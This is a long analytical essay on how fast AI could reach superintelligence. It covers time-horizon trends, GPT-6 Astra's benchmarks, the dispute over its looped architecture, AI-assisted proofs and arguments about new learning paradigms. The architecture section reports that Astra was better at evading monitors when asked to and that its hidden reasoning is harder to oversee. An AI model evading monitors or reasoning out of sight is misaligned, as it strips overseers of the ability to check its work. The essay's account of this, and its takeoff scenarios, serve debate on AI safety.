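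*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reached a similar forecast with a different argument. It starts from the idea that a new technology usually improves along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. If a new technology multiplies the benefit of an older one, several S-curves in a row can look like steady exponential growth.

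Suppose that pretraining doubles a model's ability every year for three years and then stops helping, and that reasoning then doubles it every year for another three. Ability doubles every year for six years, and someone who measured it in the fifth year would see a perfect exponential trend. But the growth would end a year later unless a third technology arrived.

In their model, a time horizon is proportional to

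base ability × (1 + *c* × reasoning ability)

where base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve and *c* sets how much reasoning adds. Ge and colleagues fitted this to METR's results for 15 leading models. Base ability reached its midpoint, where growth begins to slow, on 21 November 2024. The estimated midpoint for reasoning was 6 June 2026. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026, after which it levelled off and METR's kept rising.

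The authors presented this as a plausible alternative, not a firm prediction. They had little data, their model had more adjustable numbers than METR's, and they tested it on the same results they had used to fit it. They also assumed, without direct evidence, that the effects of base ability and reasoning multiply.

They also fitted a single S-curve, and its midpoint fell on 6 June 2025. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its midpoint, and the leading models of mid-2025 had time horizons of around 100 minutes, so the curve implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. But Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 and not among the 15 models, had an estimated time horizon of 289 minutes in Epoch AI's table. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 109 to 1,225 minutes, but adding this one model could change the fitted curve a lot.

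By November 2026 there was no sign of the slowdown. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published that month, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held from 6 June to 20 November, they grew nearly threefold. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In Ge and colleagues' model, reasoning could contribute at most another doubling after its midpoint, and base ability was already well past its own midpoint.

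This counts strongly against the date they proposed, although METR's figure describes a trend over a longer period and could hide a recent change. It counts less against the general idea of stacked S-curves, because Ge and colleagues always allowed that another breakthrough could keep growth going, and continued growth might mean that one has occurred. But that also makes the idea hard to refute, since any period of fast progress could be the start of a new S-curve that nobody has identified yet.

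METR's measurements also have weaknesses. As of its January 2026 update, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported a range of 5 to 66 hours for a single model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's records of its own research work show much slower growth between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. Naam's data is a good reason not to treat a 27-hour time horizon as the ability to do any 27-hour job, but it is weaker evidence about the pace on METR's tasks because it covers different work.

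According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), a second METR study found that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication, so readers must rely heavily on METR's judgement.

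The study also shows that internal data can change estimates of the speed-up. Anthropic's estimate was 1.7 times, and METR's rose to 1.9 times once it included models that the company had not released. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people who looked only at released models could reasonably have concluded that one model, Mythos, was a step up and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

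### What GPT-6 Astra could do

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first nine rows below come from OpenAI's launch announcement. The last row comes from OpenAI and ARC Prize, which runs the test in that row.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
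| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific computing | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench | Professional workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| SRE-Bench | Working out what a program does without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploiting recently discovered security flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% |
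| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard test | Unfamiliar puzzle games | 7.8% | 62.7% |

Astra was far better than Sol at security work and some kinds of scientific computing, but barely better at software engineering or life sciences. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many kinds of task, OpenAI's table gives Sol 60.9 and Astra 61.2, both below the 65.7 it gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol* shows a wider gap, with Sol at 47 and Astra at 53. Raschka called Astra probably the best model he had used, but noted that it was not far ahead of its rivals on Artificial Analysis' coding index.

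The largest jump was on ARC-AGI-3. In this test, a model has to explore simple turn-based games without instructions, work out the rules and the goal, and win in as few actions as possible. OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score alongside Astra's 62.7% on the standard test.

The difference comes from what the model could keep between moves. In the standard test, it carries forward only the notes it writes. For the 99.9% result, the system also kept the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condensed the record when it grew too long. With these changes, the score depended much less on the model's reasoning effort setting. Across effort settings, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard test, but never below 96.7% with retained reasoning.

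Sol's 7.8% came from the standard test, so it is fairer to compare it with Astra's 62.7%. Comparing it with 99.9% would mix the effects of a better model and a more favourable test, since OpenAI found that retained reasoning and condensing tripled its scores on the public games even before Astra. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass the standard version, but will report both scores.

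Even on the fair comparison, the score rose eightfold in eight weeks. The rise looks less sudden when other models are included. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% in April 2026 and Sol scored 7.8% in July. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released two weeks after Sol, scored 30.2% according to OpenAI's table. Anyone following the test would have seen scores rising fast, but the test was only released in March, so there was no long trend from which to predict Astra's result.

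The scoring may also have made the rise steeper. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so its score on that game can go from very low to nearly perfect once it works out the rules. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to solve the games but use far more actions than people do. With retained reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a step change, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are small and follow fixed rules.

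Astra gives little support to the idea of a cheap new method. Raschka reports that, according to Nvidia's chief executive, OpenAI was training it on about 100,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips. OpenAI had also reportedly bought tens of thousands of Mac computers for its models to practise using software. In that training, a model sees a screenshot, chooses where to click or what to type, and gets a reward if it completes the task. This is the same reinforcement learning that produced earlier reasoning models, applied to a new kind of work. Raschka concludes that Astra is still a reasoning model and that the focus on computer use is not a fundamental paradigm shift.

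### The dispute over Astra's architecture

About two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model used "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer. The report caused alarm because it suggested that Astra did part of its reasoning in a form that people could not read.

An ordinary transformer passes each token through a stack of layers once. A looped transformer passes it through some of the layers again before producing the next token. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 that runs the same 22 layers twice. This takes about as much computation as 44 separate layers, but the model stores weights for only 22. It still uses attention and, unlike an LSTM, does not pass a running memory from one token to the next.

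Looping was no secret. Public work on it goes back to 2018:

| Date | Public work | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Universal Transformers | Applied the same layer repeatedly, with more repetitions for some tokens than others |
| 2025 | Geiping and colleagues | Trained a model with 3.5 billion weights that could run 64 loops |
| 2025 | Mixture-of-Recursions | Trained a small router to choose the number of loops for each token |
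| 2025 | Ouro, from ByteDance | Ran 48 layers four times |
| July 2026 | Loopie | Used two loops in a model with 20 billion weights |

The day after the report, the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* said that The Information had compared Astra's design to the one from Geiping and colleagues.

Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* notes that OpenAI disputes the report, but OpenAI has not said publicly whether Astra loops. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, complained of "confused reporting" and said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, meaning that its chain of operations for each token is not vastly longer. That could describe a model with a few loops or an ordinary transformer with up to twice as many layers. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026)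 reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited how much looping it used. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra loops, but stresses that OpenAI had not confirmed it. He attributes most of Astra's improvement to better training methods and data.

OpenAI does accept that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. In its tests, Astra was better than Sol at evading monitors when asked to. OpenAI attributes this to Astra's greater control over what it writes and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Raschka points out that more capable models often need fewer steps, with or without loops.

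How much looping could have helped is also uncertain. Kahn mentions studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. SMELT, a stricter comparison from September 2026, gave both designs about the same number of weights, memory needs and compute per token. Raschka reports that looping saved 6.8% to 18% of training compute under those conditions. That is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.07 to 1.22, whereas the transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 6 even in small experiments.

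These comparisons may understate how much looping would help a much larger model. In the Mixture-of-Recursions experiments, the ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size, but the looped version matched or beat it at larger sizes. SMELT's largest models had 54 billion weights. Nobody has published a comparison at the scale of a leading commercial model, so outsiders cannot rule out that looping is another improvement whose value grows with compute.

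A looped model could also become more capable without a new training run. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that Astra may have a "dial" that OpenAI has set to a low number of loops but could easily turn up. Public evidence is mixed on how much extra loops would help. The model from Geiping and colleagues gained little on a common-sense test after about eight loops, but continued to improve on mathematics and programming. Other looped models have become unstable with more than a few loops. Pachocki's statement covers only the current depth of Astra's computation, so OpenAI may still be able to increase it.

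## Whether a far better method remains to be found, and who would find it

The savings from looping look far too small to produce a sudden takeoff. The human brain is the main evidence that a much bigger improvement is possible.

### The brain as an existence proof

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that some algorithm for building companies and travelling to the moon must exist, because people do these things without a more intelligent being to assign the tasks and keep the project on track. He thinks most of this algorithm is in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings.

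Byrnes also thinks the algorithm is fairly simple. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection with life on the African savannah. A person can take up industrial design, or learn to pilot a new kind of remote-controlled robot, without a redesigned brain. Byrnes expects a future AI to pick up new fields in the same way.

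The brain's learning algorithm could be small enough to fit in the genome without being simple. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. That is too little to specify the brain's roughly 150 trillion connections one by one, so most of the detail must come from growth and learning. But it is enough for about 300,000 pages of text, so even if only 1% of the genome described the learning algorithm, that would be 3,000 pages.

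Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar objection in a comment on the post. He thinks the brain is much more complex than a language model, whose core would fit in a 30-page guide, and points out that even language models took many years of research to reach their present level. Byrnes replies that the brain's complexity is easy to overstate.

Evolution gives another reason to doubt that a far better method depends on one idea. It works through small changes that usually have to be useful to spread, so the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of many improvements, and researchers who copied some of them might get some of the benefit. But one improvement could still account for most of the value, and researchers may not find the improvements in the order they evolved. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder working machines, but someone who copied a modern engine piece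 by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place.

People also learn faster than learning programs partly because they start with knowledge from evolution and earlier experience. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple video game, then removed visual clues players normally use, for example by replacing recognisable objects with plain blocks. With the main clues gone, players took more than 20 minutes to finish instead of less than two. Losing most of these clues had little effect on a learning program playing a smaller version of the game, because it had never relied on them.

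Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's driving lessons with all the data used to train a self-driving car. But he argues that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. This better comparison suggests that current methods are missing something.

The brain is strong evidence that a better way of learning is possible, but it gives little indication of when anyone will find it. Byrnes himself says that nobody knows how the cortex works. Despite decades of work and billions of dollars, researchers have dozens of conflicting theories and only toy simulations with no practical use. He guessed in 2025 that the next paradigm was probably 5 to 25 years away.

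### Why nobody would have found it already

A much better method would be worth a fortune, and thousands of capable people are looking for one. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive suddenly when they could have arrived many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, a reshaped baseball bat that caught on in 2025, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also mentions computer scientist Judea Pearl's simple framework for reasoning about cause and effect, which cleared up decades of confusion.

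The suitcase and the bat are weak examples, because few talented people have devoted their careers to improving either. The chain reaction is a closer analogy to AI, but nobody could have produced one much earlier without the necessary physics. Byrnes answers that AI researchers may also lack some piece of understanding they can't yet name.

Deep learning is probably a better example than any of these. The main components of AlexNet were public three years before it appeared, but most of the field had given up on neural networks. Far fewer people worked on AI then, and with far less money, so an idea of similar value would be harder to overlook today, unless it needed knowledge nobody had or did badly in every test people ran.

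Byrnes also compared the missing method to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had proved it when he wrote in June 2025, despite a million-dollar prize and the certainty of lasting fame. He argued that a proof still might not be extraordinarily complicated, since many proofs that are elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to discover.

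### What the Riemann proof does to the comparison

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that two groups of Lean specialists confirmed the next day that the proof was correct.

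The proof supports Byrnes's basic point. Mathematicians failed for 167 years to find a solution that existed all along, so a long record of failure by talented people is poor evidence that there is nothing to find.

The proof gives less support to the idea that the missing piece is simple. Byrnes used the Riemann Hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have an elegant answer, but its current proof is very long. In a letter quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that the argument contained far more mathematics than he had imagined it would need. A separate attempt by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who did not use AI, runs to 940 pages and is far from ready. Alpöge does expect that his own proof can be simplified enormously, and formal proofs are longer than ordinary ones because they spell out every step.

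The proof also came quickly once AI was good enough to help. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, and ends on 16 November, less than six weeks later. If AI systems can help search for a better learning method, the decades people have spent on it may be a poor guide to how much longer it will take.

But nobody can write down in advance what a better learning method looks like, whereas mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove. A computer could also check their result, while the only real test of a learning method is to train a system with it. The transformer's history suggests that small tests can miss most of a method's value, so some of the testing could be slow and expensive.

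### How far language models have come without a new method

Byrnes also assumes that language models won't reach superintelligence first. He thinks more kinds of data, more reinforcement learning and better supporting software will never get them there. He doesn't argue for this in the post, but he expected it to become clear "quite soon" whether he was right.

The table lists some mathematical results since then. The details come from Understanding AI, Hindustan Times, Anthropic's account of its August result, and Gusev and Bernal Neira's *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

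| Date in 2026 | Result | How the work was done |
|---|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI model settles the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart | The first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved |
| August | Claude raises the proven share of the zeta function's key zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2% | A staff member with no mathematical training asked it to try, and it made every mathematical choice |
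| September | An OpenAI model proves that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force | About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours |
| October | OpenAI releases hundreds of results at once | They include a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a stepping stone to the full one |
| November | Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge chose the starting point, and Claude outpaced him near the end |

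In August 2026, Byrnes still argued that language models get most of their abilities by imitating people. He thought mathematicians could understand the models' proofs fairly quickly using concepts they already had. If a model had built up a large body of mathematics of its own, he argued, its notes would be as baffling to experts as advanced number theory is to a teenager.

The later results test this view, but the evidence so far is mixed. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that the quasi-Riemann proof used many things people had already toyed with, but that the full proof looked completely different at first glance. James Maynard, also at Oxford, said that no human fully understands it yet, according to IBTimes' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But the mathematician Terence Tao said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically"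 from it, as The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports. The proof may be hard to follow because it contains deep new ideas or simply because it is so long. If mathematicians do find such ideas, Byrnes's argument from imitation will be much weaker.

Success in mathematics might not carry over to other work, either. Understanding AI suggests that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, disagrees. He argues in Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* that models already have enough raw intelligence for nearly every major field, and mostly lack specialised knowledge and context.

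Byrnes's own example of what language models can't do is starting a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Finding a proof doesn't show that language models can do this. His premise has become harder to defend, because they have now made discoveries that the best experts had failed to make. But superintelligence also requires ability in fields where results are slow to arrive and hard to check.

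Researchers who follow the evidence closely still disagree. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published a week after the Riemann proof, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. If language models reach that level, the takeoff might still be fast, but it would begin with systems the public already finds impressive.

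### Researchers who want a new approach

Yann LeCun, who designed the convolutional networks that AlexNet built on, did not change his mind after the Riemann proof. He has left Meta and launched AMI Labs to pursue a different approach. When Elon Musk responded to the proof by declaring that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun pointed out that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while AI still can't drive everywhere a person can, despite billions of hours of training data. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes him saying that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

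The Decoder's *The case against predicting tokens to build AGI* sets out LeCun's technical argument from a debate in late 2025. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses its input into a summary and predicts the next summary instead of the next image. Given a video of a tree in the wind, for example, it could ignore the movement of each leaf and still predict that the tree will stay where it is.

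This has had some success. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a robot using a version of JEPA moved objects it had never seen on command. LeCun wants to combine this kind of prediction with a system that acts and learns from the consequences, but so far such planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

LeCun also estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. That is roughly as much data as developers use to train the largest language models, though of a different kind. But Byrnes has pointed out that people born blind miss nearly all of this data and are just as intelligent, which suggests that the amount of visual data is not what matters most.

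Driving is an imperfect test of whether AI needs a new learning method. As one person replied to LeCun, a 17-year-old has 17 years of experience of the world. A car's network also has to be small enough to run on a computer in the car. Whether AI can do AI research matters more for a takeoff than whether it can drive.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-invented AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, also wants new ideas but does not reject scale. Transformer quotes him as calling 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and as saying the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers". His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $7 billion and has more than 50 employees, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*.

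Globes reported in August 2026 that Sutskever's company was close to releasing a model that updates its weights as it reads. Ordinary models hold new information only temporarily, so this could be an important change. But the description came from unnamed experts and from a researcher who had used a model from an anonymous company, so it is weak evidence that Sutskever has found a new method.

People who work on language models tend to be more confident in them. In Kantrowitz's April 2026 interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said the question of how far text models could go was settled: "it is going to go to AGI." Both sides have a commercial interest, since OpenAI sells language models while LeCun and Sutskever need investors to fund alternatives. The critics also disagree about what is missing. Some blame the architecture and others the training, so even if they are right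 that AI needs a new approach, most of their proposals could fail.

### Alexander's estimate of when the next shift will come

Even if AI does need a new paradigm, it might not take long to arrive. The blogger Scott Alexander argued this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Transformers appeared nine years before he wrote, so the next change that important should come in about nine years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so a change on that scale should take about 16 years.

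Alexander also gives a 25% chance that these changes will come within three and five years respectively. He doesn't show the calculation, but a simple assumption produces the same numbers. Suppose that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the lifetime of the current paradigm. There is then a 25% chance that it falls in the last quarter. If the nine years so far are exactly three quarters of the total, the whole lifetime is 12 years and three remain. More generally, for a paradigm that has lasted *t* years,

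chance that it ends within the next *x* years = *x* / (*t* + *x*)

The last row of the table applies the same rule to neural networks themselves, counting from Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958. Alexander does not expect anyone to replace neural networks.

| Size of the change needed | Age of the current paradigm | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
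| As big as deep learning | 16 years | About 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| As big as neural networks | 68 years | About 23 years | 68 years | 204 years |

The 25% figure doesn't depend much on the exact rule. If shifts came at random, once every nine years on average, the chance of one in the next three years would be about 28%. The figure depends much more on how big a change AI needs. Alexander argues that neural networks will stay because the brain is one. He thinks deep learning will probably stay too, because it seems a reasonable way to imitate the brain's learning on a computer. The second claim is less secure, since nobody knows how the cortex learns.

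A change as big as the transformer might also not be enough to produce human-level AI. If only half of such changes would be, the chance of getting there within three years falls to about half of Alexander's 25%. That is still a substantial risk, and he is right that needing a new paradigm is no reason to assume powerful AI is far away.

He thinks the wait could be shorter than Lindy's Law suggests. The number of AI researchers has grown very fast, and AI systems can now help them, although new ideas may get harder to find. The next idea may also take less time to produce results. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to build up to much larger training runs. The large data centres that a new method might need already exist.

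Alexander also claims that a new paradigm would probably start at the level where language models stalled, then improve at the same rate. He expects leading companies to stay with language models as long as more compute keeps improving them. If progress stalled, the companies would spend a few months trying alternatives that people had already proposed, then continue from where they had left off.

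This is partly true, because companies have little reason to switch to a method until it can match what they already have. The public may therefore not notice a new method until it is about as capable as the old one. Byrnes agrees that a new paradigm would struggle to get attention until it could do things that language models can't.

The claim about the rate is less convincing. Progress in image recognition sped up after AlexNet, and reasoning models have improved faster than other models, so a new method could match language models and then quickly surpass them.

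Not everyone has to wait for language models to stall before pursuing other methods. Transformer notes that Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 for very large models that simulate the world, and investors have already put billions into companies like Sutskever's. Byrnes expects the crucial work to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their findings. These researchers don't need a leading company to change its strategy first.

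### Whether AI systems would make the discovery

Byrnes expects people to find the new paradigm, using language models as tools much as they use search engines or programming software. He doubts that it would matter much if language models found it instead, because he is mainly concerned with what happens afterwards. But whether language models could find it would affect how soon the discovery came and who was likely to make it.

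AI systems already help with everyday research. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Among those who said that AI saved them time, 46% lost over a quarter of that time checking its work. These time savings are weak evidence that AI can come up with a new paradigm.

The work on the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence that AI can originate a method. According to the same paper, Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 other agents for the partial result in August. In November, Alpöge guided Claude to a promising starting point, but he wrote in the letter Zvi quotes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". IBTimes reports that Claude's technical advances went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

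Even so, Claude was working on a problem that people had already stated precisely. To find a new way for machines to learn, an AI system might first have to recognise a problem that nobody has stated clearly.

Gusev and Bernal Neira gave their own agents more freedom. They told groups of agents to make useful progress in fields such as optimisation and thermodynamics, and supplied papers and computing tools but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and estimated that a full review would take them months. Much of the output seemed to be the gradual progress that makes up most ordinary science.

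The agents were not looking for new AI methods, so the experiment doesn't show that they could find one. But it suggests that if thousands of agents each proposed changes to how AI systems learn, people might not have time to pick out the one that mattered, especially if it did badly in small tests. Agents could run many of the tests themselves, but large training runs would still need a lot of compute.

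Researchers have expected this kind of automation for some time. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), Field interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI systems first help with programming, then handle parts of a research project, and finally do research by themselves. One participant from a leading company thought a model that was really good at coding would need only a little more work to become superhuman at AI research. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than participants from companies.

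The interviews are a useful record of what informed people thought, but not a representative poll. The team invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, many of whom it found through their work on self-improving AI or through personal recommendations. The interviews also took place before the mathematical results of 2026. Four participants expected systems to progress from programming tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more. METR's estimate of up to 27 hours in November 2026 suggests that AI is well on the way to 40 hours, though METR's tasks are easier to check than most research.

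If AI systems find the next paradigm, the companies with the best unreleased models would have an advantage, because they could run more agents than anyone else and test promising ideas in their own data centres. But Gusev and Bernal Neira used ordinary coding agents, and some of their results came from a model that had been publicly available for almost two months. A small group with a good idea of where to look could run a similar search, and the group could also test the results if the new method needed little compute.

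## How far the first useful version would be from superintelligence

The people or AI systems that found a better method would still have to turn it into a superintelligence. Those who expect a sudden takeoff disagree with those who expect a gradual one mainly about how far the first useful version would be from superintelligence.

### Two routes to a fast takeoff

Bostrom's formula from *Superintelligence* gives two reasons why the gap might close quickly:

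rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it.

Suppose 1,000 researchers work on a system and each step of improvement takes 1,000 person-years, so they make one step a year. If AI systems then start doing the work of another 9,000 researchers, the pace rises to ten steps a year. If somebody instead finds a method that cuts each step to 100 person-years, the original 1,000 researchers also make ten steps a year, without help from AI. With both changes, the pace would be 100 steps a year.

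Most people who expect a fast takeoff from language models assume that AI is hard to improve and getting harder, but that AI systems will add research effort faster than the difficulty grows. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of this kind, there are millions of person-years of research between the first impressive systems and superintelligence. Similarly, Greenblatt's median guess in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* is that in the first year after AI takes over all the research at a company, the company would make as much progress as it would from a millionfold increase in compute.

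Byrnes puts little weight on self-improvement because he thinks a new method would make the problem much easier. He also thinks an AI that is excellent at AI research must already have a competence that carries over to every other field, so the part people disagree about would be over by then. Yudkowsky has historically put much more weight on AI improving itself.

### Byrnes's scenario in numbers

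In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also his upper limit for the calendar time. The person-year figure in *AI 2027* is more than 30,000 times higher.

A "seemingly irrelevant" method can still be useful. Byrnes compares the new method at this stage to probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that reason about uncertainty. It wins on a few benchmarks and has some commercial uses and enthusiastic supporters, but hardly anyone sees it as a route to AGI. The new method might even be making money in robotics. It would stop seeming irrelevant once it could help with AI research, open up a huge new market, or lead many people to believe that AGI was close.

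Byrnes's lower limit of zero covers the case where one training run passes both thresholds, perhaps within the same week. The resulting system would still have to learn subjects missing from its training. If it had never encountered cryptocurrency, for example, it would have to spend a day reading about it and playing with the code, after which Byrnes expects it would understand cryptocurrency better than any human expert.

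He also guesses that training such a system from scratch would take about one gaming graphics card, or a thousandth of the compute used to train leading language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a thousandth of which is 2 × 10²². He thinks a researcher with a single card might need many months, but expects a real project to use about ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. Ten chips each performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need 23 days at full speed, so his figures are roughly consistent.

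Byrnes's estimates are still guesses. He bases them on his views about what the brain computes and does not defend them in the post. A comment on the post estimates that a human brain performs very roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime, which is 15 times Byrnes's figure and about what it took to train GPT-3. According to the comment, this much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 by 2030. Even at the higher figure, a great many organisations could afford to train a system that learned as efficiently as a brain.

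Other commenters doubted that a lifetime is the right measure. Evolution took a vast amount of trial and error to produce the brain, and a research project might have to repeat some of it. Another objection is that counting arithmetic makes graphics cards look too strong next to the brain, whose strength is in moving information across a huge number of connections. The commenter who raised this said it would take 5,000 modern chips to match one brain, but had got the figure from a chatbot and not checked it. If the figure were right, the scenario would need a data centre rather than a basement.

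### Why early versions might attract no attention

Byrnes expects such a short gap mainly because the new method would not copy people. A language model learns in pretraining to produce what a person would write next. This gives it a great deal of human knowledge early, so it becomes useful quickly, but he thinks it also limits the model to roughly what people already know.

People don't learn from each other the way language models learn from text. If Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she notices and asks what he means instead of repeating it in similar situations. Children who grow up without a grammatical language even invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained without any grammatical text would not start producing it.

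A system that learned like Alice couldn't use an expert's knowledge until it could understand it. Byrnes argues that by then it could also go beyond what the expert knew. Every obstacle to superintelligence that he can think of would also stop the system from using language well or doing intellectual work that language models can't do. Developers would therefore have to remove those obstacles while the system still looked unimpressive, and would then have little left to do to reach superintelligence.

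He adds that the system could far exceed the human level. Developers could give it more units than a brain has, run it faster, and make copies that share what they learn. They could also make it more curious about ideas and less interested in status and gossip.

A new method has to outdo language models before anyone pays attention to it, and this has become harder since 2025 because language models now help to prove famous conjectures. But the public would also be used to very capable AI by the time a new method succeeded, so the final jump would be from impressive to superhuman AI, even if the method itself had previously looked unimpressive.

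Byrnes doubts that anyone would use the early versions for real work, even inside the project. The team would not need revenue to pay for more chips. An engineer could spend a month making the system much better instead of preparing it for customers. Some developers might also hold it back for safety or ethical reasons.

However, learning without imitation doesn't guarantee that a system will pass straight through the human range, since most people learn by understanding and never surpass the experts in any field. One commenter also pointed out that people learn much faster from others than by themselves. A system that learned from people in the same way might slow down once it had caught up with the best of them, because it would have nobody left to learn from.

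### Christiano's case for a slightly worse version

Paul Christiano set out the main case for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He argued that a very powerful AI will come before an incredibly powerful one and will already change the world. For example, he expected AI that could raise economic growth to 50% a year to come before AI that could raise it to 100%, probably by some years. His test for a slow takeoff, as AI Impacts quotes it, requires world output to double over four years before it doubles in one, and over eight years before it doubles in two.

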